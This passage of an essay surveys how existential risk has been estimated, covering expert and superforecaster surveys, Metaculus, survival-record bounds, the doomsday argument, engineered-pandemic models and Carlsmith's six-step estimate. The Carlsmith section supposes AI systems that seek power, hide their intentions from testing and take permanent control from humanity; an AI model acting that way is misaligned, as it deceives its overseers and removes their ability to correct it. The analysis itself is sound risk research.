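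The median estimate for AI is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, which suggests that respondents thought an AI able to kill a billion people would kill everyone. For natural pandemics, the extinction figure is a hundredth of the figure for a billion deaths. The survey also reflects the concerns of its time, with nanotechnology accounting for 5.5 percentage points, slightly more than AI. In 2020, Ord put all "other" human-made dangers, including nanotechnology, at 2%.

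Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero risk, so the medians may be too high. They also warned of unpacking bias, in which an event seems more likely once someone lists the ways it could happen, and of the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. The survey form listed eight causes of mass death, which could easily have triggered both.

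The sample was another weakness. The conference attracted people interested in catastrophe, and if only 13 of them answered, as Aird's count suggests, the median is one person's answer, the seventh-highest.

People kept citing the survey because they had few alternatives. It gave a total and a breakdown in one short table, under the name of an Oxford institute. Wikipedia's article *Global catastrophic risk* still reproduced the results in October 2021, along with the warning to take them with a grain of salt. Ezra Karger, an economist who later helped to run the 2022 tournament, looked for earlier estimates. He told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he had found nothing systematic. He did find a conference survey, apparently this one, in which people "had really quickly written down their forecasts".

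### How the 2022 tournament worked

In the summer of 2021, Karger and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the first superforecasters, applied for money to run a larger study. Ord's book had recently come out, and Covid had made pandemics a pressing subject. Karger and Tetlock wanted to know whether other experts would give estimates like Ord's. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts had published or worked on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats.

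The organisers spent about six months writing definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to extinction. All participants answered questions about catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, on topics such as AI spending, and could answer more of them. Participants started with background material that included earlier forecasts, several of which put the risk from AI at 5%.

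Forecasting took place in four stages. Participants first answered alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. In the fourth, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and together they wrote more than five million words.

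It is difficult to pay forecasters for accuracy when the outcome will not be known until 2100, or when extinction would leave no one to pay. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, the 2022 proposal behind the tournament, combined rewards for short-range accuracy with other ways to judge long-range forecasts. The organisers offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurate predictions of other participants' answers. For example, someone who put the risk of extinction at 10% could still earn a bonus by correctly predicting that the superforecasters' median would be 1%.

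The second payment is based on the idea that if other people are working hard to find the truth, a participant can predict their answers well by looking for the truth too. But a participant can also do well by knowing which opinions are common, because the payment rewards agreement with the crowd. Nobody yet knows whether the crowd is right about 2100.

### What the forecasters answered

In the table below, the rows for AI and nuclear war give the median estimate of specialists in each field. The rows for all causes give the median for the whole expert group.

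| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | almost the same |

AI is the largest named part of both totals, but for superforecasters AI and nuclear war together make up less than half of the 1%. The main tournament did not ask about extinction from pathogens because its funders worried that the discussion might help someone cause it. A reader's comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the superforecasters' figure for engineered pathogens as 0.01%, a seventh of their figure for nuclear war. Ord thought engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, so he and the superforecasters disagreed about the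 relative size of the risks as well as the total.

Karger had suspected that experts might be worse at handling small probabilities, which would make them overestimate every risk. The two groups' close agreement on non-human causes counts against that. Both could use the same record of impacts and eruptions to estimate those risks. Their estimates diverged for risks with no such record.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the effects of powerful AI systems than about whether they would arrive. Experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a list of abilities, by 2046, and superforecasters expected one by 2060. AI specialists gave a 25% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. According to Rodriguez and Harris, the less worried participants also expected regulation to work better and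 people to refrain from using dangerous systems.

Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risk. Each person's general outlook, such as how well they think societies cope with shocks, could explain this. If so, the estimates that make up one person's total are not independent evidence, because a pessimistic outlook would raise all of them.

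Individual answers varied far more than the two medians suggest. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion*, analysed 157 answers about extinction from both groups together. Five, all from superforecasters, were exactly zero. He excluded those and gave the rest as annual risks. Compounded over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, his figures come to:

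| Position among the non-zero answers | Risk of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 5th percentile | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Median | 2.2% |
| 95th percentile | 49% |
| Highest | 96% |

Estimates of the risk from AI alone ranged over many orders of magnitude among superforecasters, and also among AI experts.

Because the answers are so spread out, the method of averaging can change the total by roughly a factor of ten. Grilo's mean annual risk of 0.165% is nearly six times his median. That mean would compound to about 12% by 2100, although averaging the participants' century totals directly would give a lower figure. His geometric mean would compound to about 1%.

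The tournament's confidence intervals can hide this. For the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk, the top of the interval is only about twice the bottom. But that interval measures only how much the median might change with a different sample of superforecasters, not how much individual superforecasters disagree or how far their median might be from the truth.

### Why so few people changed their minds

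The organisers had hoped that experts would contribute knowledge and superforecasters judgement, and that the two groups would move towards a shared estimate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group substantially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Even the most active participants mostly kept their views, although participants could earn money by persuading others.

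Poor discussion may be part of the reason. Several participants described their experience in comments on the announcement. One recalled that his team consisted of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. He had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. Another had had good conversations about such subjects elsewhere, but he doubted that a comment thread could produce one and had wanted to set up calls.

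A follow-up study gives reason to doubt that better discussion would have been enough. The 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger thought they understood one another's arguments by the end, but their views hardly converged. The researchers also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and asked how each answer would change people's minds. The best question was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

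Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions because nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. That pattern could also arise without bias, since someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Karger and colleagues also found that the same people overestimated how worried everyone else was, which is harder to explain without bias.

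Participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have predicted well only because their own opinions were typical, since most participants gave fairly low estimates and people often assume that others think as they do. The result therefore doesn't show that the lower estimates are more accurate.

### Who took part

Commenters on the tournament's announcement quote two comparisons from its full report that are relevant to the experts' 6% estimate. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

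Effective altruists have argued for years that existential risk deserves more attention, so their presence could have raised the experts' median. They made up 42% of the 80 experts, or about 34 people. If all 34 gave answers in the top half, removing them would lower the median to about the 29th percentile of the original answers. If they were no more worried than the rest, removing them would not change the median. The true effect presumably lies somewhere between. Some experts may also have gone to a meetup because they had already concluded from the evidence that the risk is high.

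The effect of the dropouts is harder to guess. One commenter argues that a months-long tournament about the end of the world is a much stranger commitment for a working scientist than for a superforecaster, who already forecasts as a hobby, so the experts who agreed to it might be unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that humanity could soon die out. He suggests recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a comparison group, which would help separate the effect of expertise from that of being willing to sign up.

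Superforecasters are also a selected group, who earned the title mostly on political and economic questions that were settled within about two years. They may have learned to expect little change, because little usually changes in two years. That habit could make their forecasts about the next 78 years less accurate, though it could also make them less easily swayed by exciting stories about catastrophe.

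### The record on questions that have been settled

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, including questions about AI, energy and weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate on them. This removes greater accuracy as a reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimate of 1%. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to rule out chance. Superforecasters and experts were both much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

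Neither group predicted AI progress well. Forecasters had given probabilities for scores on three tests of language models and for an AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to what happened, and experts 24.6%. The largest surprise was the Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

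Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as was actually removed. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on these questions, so their better record on AI did not reflect a general ability to predict technology.

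Superforecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. That doesn't prove their estimates of extinction are too low, and it accounts for little of the gap between their estimate of the risk from AI and that of AI specialists. Suppose the annual risk from AI is zero until an advanced system arrives and constant afterwards. Moving the arrival from 2060 to 2040 would increase the years of exposure before 2100 from 40 to 60, and raise the superforecasters' estimate from 0.38% to about 0.57%. To get close to the specialists' 3%, superforecasters would have to change their minds about what such systems would do.

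The Forecasting Research Institute also divided participants into four groups by short-range accuracy and compared their estimates of risk for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The settled questions therefore give no reason to raise or lower the estimate of total risk.

Two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as individual forecasters. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A formula that always predicts no change would also be right about extinction every year until the year it happened. Success on these questions is therefore weak evidence of skill at judging the risk of a catastrophe.

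The results support taking the median of participants' forecasts, which was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But the median could not correct mistakes that most participants shared, such as expecting slow progress on the AI tests. Similarly, if both groups share a mistaken assumption about extinction, adding more members of either group will not correct it.

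Small probabilities are also hard to elicit and test. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most evidence on good forecasting comes from questions whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, and that nobody yet knows how best to elicit forecasts of rare events. If 500 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, about five should happen. If the chance is 0.1%, the likely number is zero or one. Telling the two apart would take hundreds of such questions, and the tournament had 172 questions in total. In the organisers' separate survey of the public, the answer scale could also change the results enormously.

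More of the questions will resolve in 2030, testing forecasts made eight years ahead. The institute has also announced work on better methods for estimating low probabilities and a panel of experts who will forecast AI progress repeatedly. Repeated forecasts would at least show whether people revise their estimates after earlier ones turn out to be wrong.

### The running total on Metaculus

A tournament records what people thought in one period, whereas forecasters on Metaculus can update their answers at any time. The question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, posed by the user jzima (2017), has by far the longest record here. In November 2025 the combined answer was 1%, from about 1,700 forecasters. They were not a random sample either, since anyone can join and choose which questions to answer.

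The figure matches the superforecasters' median, but the forecasts differ on smaller disasters. A related Metaculus question gave a 35% chance that the world population would fall by at least 10% within a five-year period before 2100, compared with 9% from superforecasters and 20% from experts. If extinction would always involve such a fall, dividing each group's extinction estimate by its estimate for the smaller disaster gives the chance that such a disaster ends in extinction. That chance is about 3% on Metaculus, 11% for superforecasters and 30% for experts. Dividing one median by another is crude, but the results suggest that the groups disagree about both how likely a disaster is and how well humanity would recover from one.

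Metaculus forecasts on different questions also imply different risks of extinction. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the EA Forum, found a 0.3% chance of extinction by 2100 on the same question at another date. A series of separate questions implied a 12.16% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%, or 3.66% using Metaculus's own weighted combination of forecasts. A 95% fall would leave about 400 million people alive, so these figures alone don't contradict the 0.3%. But in late 2025 forecasters on another question, only 44 of them, put the chance of extinction within 20 years of a fall below 400 million at 22%. Multiplying gives 2.7% or 0.8%, both well above 0.3%. Different people answered at different times, so no single forecaster need have been inconsistent, but the total depends on which questions a reader combines.

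Metaculus's scoring also biases its estimates downward. The site can award points only if humanity survives, so a forecaster who cares about points should put the risk close to zero, whatever they believe.

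## Estimates calculated from the survival record and from causal models

Forecasters on Metaculus can enter 1% without showing their reasoning. Researchers who calculate a risk have to set out their steps, so critics can dispute one step and accept the rest. Some researchers start from how long humanity has lasted and work out which yearly risks fit that record. Others multiply the probabilities of the events in a causal chain, as Fodor did.

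### The bound on natural risk

Suppose that natural hazards such as asteroids, eruptions and diseases have always carried the same yearly risk of extinction, m. The chance of surviving one year is then 1 − m, and the chance of surviving 200,000 years, roughly the age of *Homo sapiens*, is

(1 − m)^200,000 ≈ e^(−200,000m)

If the extinction rate m were 1 in 10,000, the chance of humanity surviving this long would be about 1 in 485 million, so its survival would have required extraordinary luck. If m were 1 in a million, the chance would be 82%, and its survival would be unsurprising.

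*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) bounds the yearly extinction risk, m, by choosing how improbable humanity's survival is allowed to have been. The probability of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−200,000m). Setting this to one in a million makes the exponent −13.8, so m is 13.8 ÷ 200,000, or about 1 in 14,500, which the paper rounds to 1 in 14,000. Setting it to one in ten makes the exponent −2.3 and m 1 in 87,000. The paper's lowest bound also uses one in ten, but over the 2 million years since the genus *Homo* appeared, which gives 1 in 870,000.

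| Yearly natural risk | Chance of lasting 200,000 years | Chance of lasting 2 million years | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 485 million | effectively zero | 1% |
| 1 in 14,500 | 1 in a million | effectively zero | 0.7% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 79% | 10% | 0.01% |

The method covers every long-standing natural hazard, including undiscovered ones, because an unknown hazard would have had the same 200,000 years to kill everyone. Its results also don't depend much on which fossil counts as the first modern human. Using a Moroccan fossil from about 315,000 years ago tightens the first two bounds to about 1 in 23,000 and 1 in 137,000.

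The bound from the genus is less reliable. *Homo* has lasted 2 million years, but several of its species died out in that time, so its record is evidence about how often the whole genus disappears. Someone interested in the risk to *Homo sapiens* alone might prefer a bound of 1 in 87,000.

The 10% is the chance of surviving 200,000 years if the yearly risk were 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the risk is that high. Calculating the second probability requires a prior, although after such a long survival record, only a prior that very strongly favored high rates would still give them much probability.

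### Whether survivors can learn from having survived

However high or low the true risk, anyone who studies it will find that their ancestors survived. A critic can therefore object that humanity's long survival record is a precondition for studying the risk and carries no information about its size. Statisticians call this an observation selection effect.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the objection by adding a second event to the model, the point when a species becomes able to study its own past. They then asked how likely a 200,000-year record would be among species that reach this point.

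The objection succeeds completely if every species takes the same time to reach the point where it can study its past. If that time were exactly 195,000 years, every species that studied its past would have survived at least that long, and only the last 5,000 years would count as evidence. The one-in-ten bound would loosen from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 2,200.

The objection is much weaker if chance affects how long a species takes to produce scientists. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000, and a species that survived would take a million years on average to produce scientists. Nearly all such species would die out first. The few that produced scientists would do so after about 1,000 years on average, because a species that took longer would probably be extinct. Their scientists would therefore find evidence of about 1,000 years of ancestors. People have found 200,000 years'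 worth, which counts against a high risk even after allowing for selection. If a single chance event produces observers at a constant rate, correcting for selection loosens the two bounds to at most about 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 53,000.

Some models fall between these cases, with observers needing many steps to appear or becoming steadily more likely over time. With enough steps, the timing becomes almost fixed and the objection applies again. The researchers needed 16 steps to make a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 compatible with a typical wait of about 200,000 years. That model gave less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of observers appearing within 10,000 years, which they considered far too confident. They point out that modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, whereas people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000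 years ago. Early art is much less advanced than fossil dating, so this is better evidence that the timing varied than that scientists could have appeared within 10,000 years.

Their other check avoids the problem better because it uses records that don't depend on humans having survived. Fossil estimates of mammal extinction rates are as high as 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000 per species. The median human-like species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. Mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years. These figures are all consistent with the main bounds.

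Supervolcanoes erupt about once every 17,000 years, according to a recent estimate. That rate would exceed the 1 in 87,000 bound if every eruption threatened extinction, but evidence from the largest eruption of the past 2 million years suggests that not every eruption does. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after that eruption, which happened 74,000 years ago, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at that time. The ape evidence is useful because humans could be studying this question even if orangutans had died out.

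### Dangers without a long record

The bound applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, so the same formula gives a bound of 2.3 ÷ 80, or 2.9% a year, at the one-in-ten standard. A yearly risk of 2.9% would mean a 95% chance of extinction within a century. Eighty years of survival therefore rule out almost no estimate that anyone has seriously proposed, and technologies that don't exist yet have no track record.

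Some hazards are only partly natural. Air travel could spread a disease that would once have killed people in a single region, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The bound still helps to assess these risks. Suppose someone claims that natural disease now carries a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of extinction. For the claim to be true, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 using the lowest bound, and the person making it has to explain what could have caused such an increase.

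The survival record implies that natural extinction risk is well below 1% a century. Ord's estimates for natural causes add up to about 0.02%, which is consistent with that.

### The doomsday argument

Some philosophers and physicists have tried to infer more from the survival record than an upper limit on natural risk. The doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter, Richard Gott and John Leslie developed in several versions, is meant to estimate the total risk from all causes. It assumes that people alive today have no reason to think they live unusually early or late in human history.

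Gott's version uses time. If the present is a random moment in humanity's history, there is a 2.5% chance that it falls in the last 2.5%. In that case, the 200,000 years so far are at least 97.5% of the whole, and at most 200,000 ÷ 39, or about 5,100 years, remain. This matches the review by Beard and colleagues, which gives a less than 2.5% chance that humanity fails to last another 5,100 years. By the same reasoning, the chance that humanity ends within the next century is 100 ÷ 200,100, or 0.05%.

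Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, counted people instead of years. A simplified version of the calculation goes like this:

1. About 100 billion people have been born so far, so someone born now is roughly the 100-billionth human.
2. If that person is a random draw from everyone who will ever live, the chance that the final total exceeds N is 100 billion ÷ N.
3. About 140 million people are born each year. The chance that the total never reaches 100.14 billion, meaning that humanity ends within a year, is 0.14%.
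4. Nobody knows the number of past births exactly, so Simpson let it vary by a factor of three either way. Low counts raise the risk more than high counts lower it, and the average comes to about 0.17%.

Simpson puts the risk at about 0.2% a year and reports a 13% chance that humanity does not survive the 21st century. On his assumptions, humanity has an even chance of producing another 100 billion people, which would take about 700 years at the current birth rate. His formula counts births until there are no more, so the 0.2% is a yearly risk of extinction.

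For the coming year, the version that counts time gives a risk of 1 in 200,000, and the version that counts births gives 0.14%, which is 280 times as high. The difference comes entirely from population growth. An average of 500,000 people a year have been born over the past 200,000 years, but 140 million are born each year now, so a year uses up a much larger share of humanity's supposed quota of births than of its quota of years.

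Philosophers call this the problem of the reference class, the group from which a person counts as a random draw. Simpson thinks it is harmless. Someone born in Scotland can count the people born further south within Scotland, Europe or the world, and each count gives a fair guess at how many were born further north in the same group. But he rules out choosing a group because of a recent landmark. For example, counting only people born since the invention of nuclear weapons would predict doom very soon for no good reason. That rule seems right, but it doesn't settle whether to count years or births, since neither depends on a recent landmark. Simpson also mentions counting moments of experience. If people came to live almost indefinitely, births could nearly stop while humanity continued, and the choice would matter even more.

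Another well-known reply to the doomsday argument is that a person is more likely to exist at all if there are a great many people, which makes a large human population more probable to begin with, by just enough to cancel the argument. Simpson answers that a universe can hold many people either in a few huge civilisations or in many small ones. Suppose a million balls are divided into urns and numbered from 1 within each urn. There could be 10,000 urns of 100 balls, or ten urns of 100,000. If someone draws a ball marked 20, the small urns are a thousand times as likely, because 10,000 balls carry that number in the first case and only ten in the second. This ratio would be the same for any total number of balls.

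This answer works only for someone who doesn't know how large civilisations usually grow. If the mix of urn sizes is known, the number 20 only rules out urns with fewer than 20 balls. Simpson's result also depends on his prior for the size of the smallest civilisation, in which every order of magnitude is equally likely. If every size up to a million times the number of births so far were equally likely instead, the estimated yearly risk would fall from 0.14% to about 0.01%. There is hardly any evidence for choosing between these priors.

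Beard and colleagues rate such arguments as highly accessible, since anyone can work through them in an afternoon, and very low on everything else they assessed. They still think the arguments can help set a prior before looking at evidence about particular dangers, as Leslie and Wells did. But the method can give a risk of 0.05% or 12% for the next century, depending on the unit used, so it doesn't narrow the prior much.

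### Three models of an engineered pandemic

The doomsday argument uses no facts about weapons or diseases, so it can't show which danger to work on. Causal models can, but they require many more assumptions. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated biological risk in three ways. For the first, they took the medians directly from the 2008 Oxford survey.

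Their second model starts with research on dangerous pathogens. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had estimated a yearly chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that an accident in such research in the United States would cause a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that a quarter of the research happens in the United States, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year worldwide. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would end in existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

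The third model extrapolates from past attacks and wars, whose death tolls roughly follow a power law. For biological and chemical terrorism the exponent is 0.5, which means that attacks with at least ten times as many deaths are about three times rarer. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is 5 billion to the power −0.5, or about 1 in 70,000. If there is one attack a year and a 10% chance that so many deaths lead to extinction, the yearly risk of extinction is about 1 in 700,000. For wars, the model uses an exponent of 0.41, one new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons cause the deaths, and the same 10% chance of extinction.

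| Source of the estimate | Existential risk over a century |
|---|---|
| 2008 survey, engineered pandemics | 1 in 50 |
| Pathogen research, high end | 1 in 12,500 |
| Pathogen research, low end | 1 in 625,000 |
| Terrorism, extrapolated | 1 in 7,000 |
| War, extrapolated | 1 in 20,000 |

The highest figure is about 12,500 times the lowest. The extrapolations are also fragile, because nobody has observed an attack remotely like the ones they describe. Changing the exponent for terrorism from 0.5 to 0.4 would multiply the result by nine, and changing it to 0.6 would divide it by nine. The formula also treats every attack as killing at least one person, but of the 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, only one killed anybody. Counting only lethal attacks lowers the terrorism figure by a factor of about 40.

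A bigger problem is that estimates based on historical data may be too low. Past attackers could not design a pathogen with modern biotechnology, but future attackers may be able to do so cheaply. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that their models based on historical data leave out this main source of future risk, and that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. They offered the numbers for rough comparisons, so quoting any one of them as the risk of an engineered pandemic misuses it.

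Estimates based on the same model can still differ widely. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk from experiments with modified influenza, one by Lipsitch and Inglesby and one by Fouchier. Both used the same simple model, in which someone catches the virus in a laboratory and containment then fails, but their results differ by more than seven orders of magnitude.

### Carlsmith's six steps

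Carlsmith (2021) had even less historical evidence to work with. His report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the chance that by 2070 humanity permanently loses control to AI systems that seek power because of problems with their objectives. These systems would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what having power over people would let them do.

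| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
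| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Steps 3 and 5 lower the result most. On step 3, Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many faulty systems, and regulation and liability to make companies wary of the rest. But a system might hide its intentions, and competition might push companies to deploy one they had doubts about. On step 5, he noted that $1 trillion is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, so people could still regain control after a disaster of that size.

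Modest disagreements about each step produce a large disagreement about the final estimate. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives a final estimate of 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%. Carlsmith's low and high values produced estimates from about 1% to 40%. He admits that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

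In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to over 10%. The note included no new figures for the separate steps, so readers can't tell what changed his mind. Raising only steps 3 and 5 from 40% to 57% would double the total.

The probability of each of Carlsmith's steps, like Fodor's, must be conditional on the earlier steps. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that AI is difficult to control. If it is, steps 3, 4 and 5 have probabilities of 70%, 85% and 70%; otherwise they have probabilities of 10%, 45% and 10%. The averages are 40%, 65% and 40%, which are Carlsmith's figures, and multiplying them with his figures for the other steps gives 5.1%. But the three steps tend to happen together, because each is more likely if control is difficult. Calculating the total for each case separately and then averaging gives 10.4%. Carlsmith warns that people may fail to adjust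 enough for the earlier steps, which would make the estimate from a long chain too low.

As a partial check, he compressed the argument into three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doubted that this removed much bias, since he was already used to the longer version. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument differently, with a separate claim about whether systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training. Every extra factor below 100% lowers the product unless the estimator raises the others to compensate.

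The chain also leaves out other routes to the same catastrophe, such as someone building the system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore regarded 5% as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two. He also excluded catastrophes in which people misuse AI that obeys them, so his figure covers only part of the existential risk from AI.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

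Very small results have a problem of their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that any calculated risk is conditional on the argument behind it being sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the argument is sound, the risk that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report estimates the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it does, the total risk is about one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

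A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Experts have also made large mistakes when much depended on the answer. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without knowing about radioactivity, which heats it from within.

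Good papers also contain small errors. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be 1 in 200 million if the yearly risk were 1 in 10,000, but their own formula gives 1 in 485 million. The error doesn't affect their conclusion, but a similar one elsewhere could matter.

Critics worried that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk that the collider at Brookhaven in New York would create a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, far larger than the estimated risk. The safety case did contain an error. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but ignored that observers can only find themselves on planets that survived. The collider had been running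 for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed. Their corrected calculation still gave a tiny risk, below one in a trillion per year.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. No human argument is reliable enough to support a figure that low for the overall risk. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that the safety argument was flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it was, the risk would be 10^−12, which is 10^28 times higher.

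Correcting a mistake in a moderate risk estimate, such as Carlsmith's 5%, is as likely to lower it as to raise it. But an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so correcting nearly any mistake that matters will raise it. Ord and colleagues also allow for mistakes in their own reasoning. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion should stand, the risk rises to about one in 10 million.

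The hard part is choosing the probability of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues used one in a thousand for illustration, but they admit that nobody has much idea of the right figure for the collider. If it were one in a billion, the correction would disappear. They recommend adding independent arguments, so that disaster requires several separate mistakes. Mangano and Steven Giddings did this for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes would evaporate, and that stable ones would probably keep their electric charge, which a dangerous one would have to lose. If both claims were wrong, they argued, the survival of very dense stars still ruled out black holes that would quickly consume the Earth.

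For natural hazards, the survival record limits how large the risk could be even if a model's estimate is wrong. Salotti estimates the asteroid risk at 1 in 300 million, and the record limits natural risk to about 0.1% a century. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the estimate is badly wrong, that possibility adds at most about one in a million to the risk. The record sets no such limit for engineered pandemics and AI, so a very low estimate from a model deserves much less trust for those risks.

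### Which methods are worth the effort

Beard and colleagues compared methods by how well they use the limited evidence, how well they handle uncertainty, whether a small research group could carry them out, and whether the results help people make decisions. They wanted researchers to make more use of structured ways of questioning experts, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer in several rounds and see the group's anonymous answers in between. Models based on historical data have the advantage that critics can see how they work, but Beard and colleagues warned that clear steps don't make a result objective. For example, Hellman estimated the risk of nuclear war by multiplying the probabilities of four events, but he openly selected his evidence so as not to seem "alarmist".

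Seth Baum replied to Beard and his co-authors in the same year. In his summary for his institute, GCRI, he notes that the methods they rated as giving better results are generally harder to use. A small group with little money will therefore tend to produce weaker estimates. Beard and his co-authors answered in *Existential Risk Assessment* that researchers could still easily improve how they choose and apply methods. Baum's trade-off probably holds for researchers who already use each method well, but many don't, and they could improve their estimates without taking on a harder method.

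Baum also stresses that the probability of an existential catastrophe depends on how severe an event might become as well as how likely it is to begin. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had some data on how often attacks and accidents occur, but they had to guess the chance that one would end in extinction. They used 10% in one model and 1 in 10,000 in another. Better records of past outbreaks would do little to improve those guesses.

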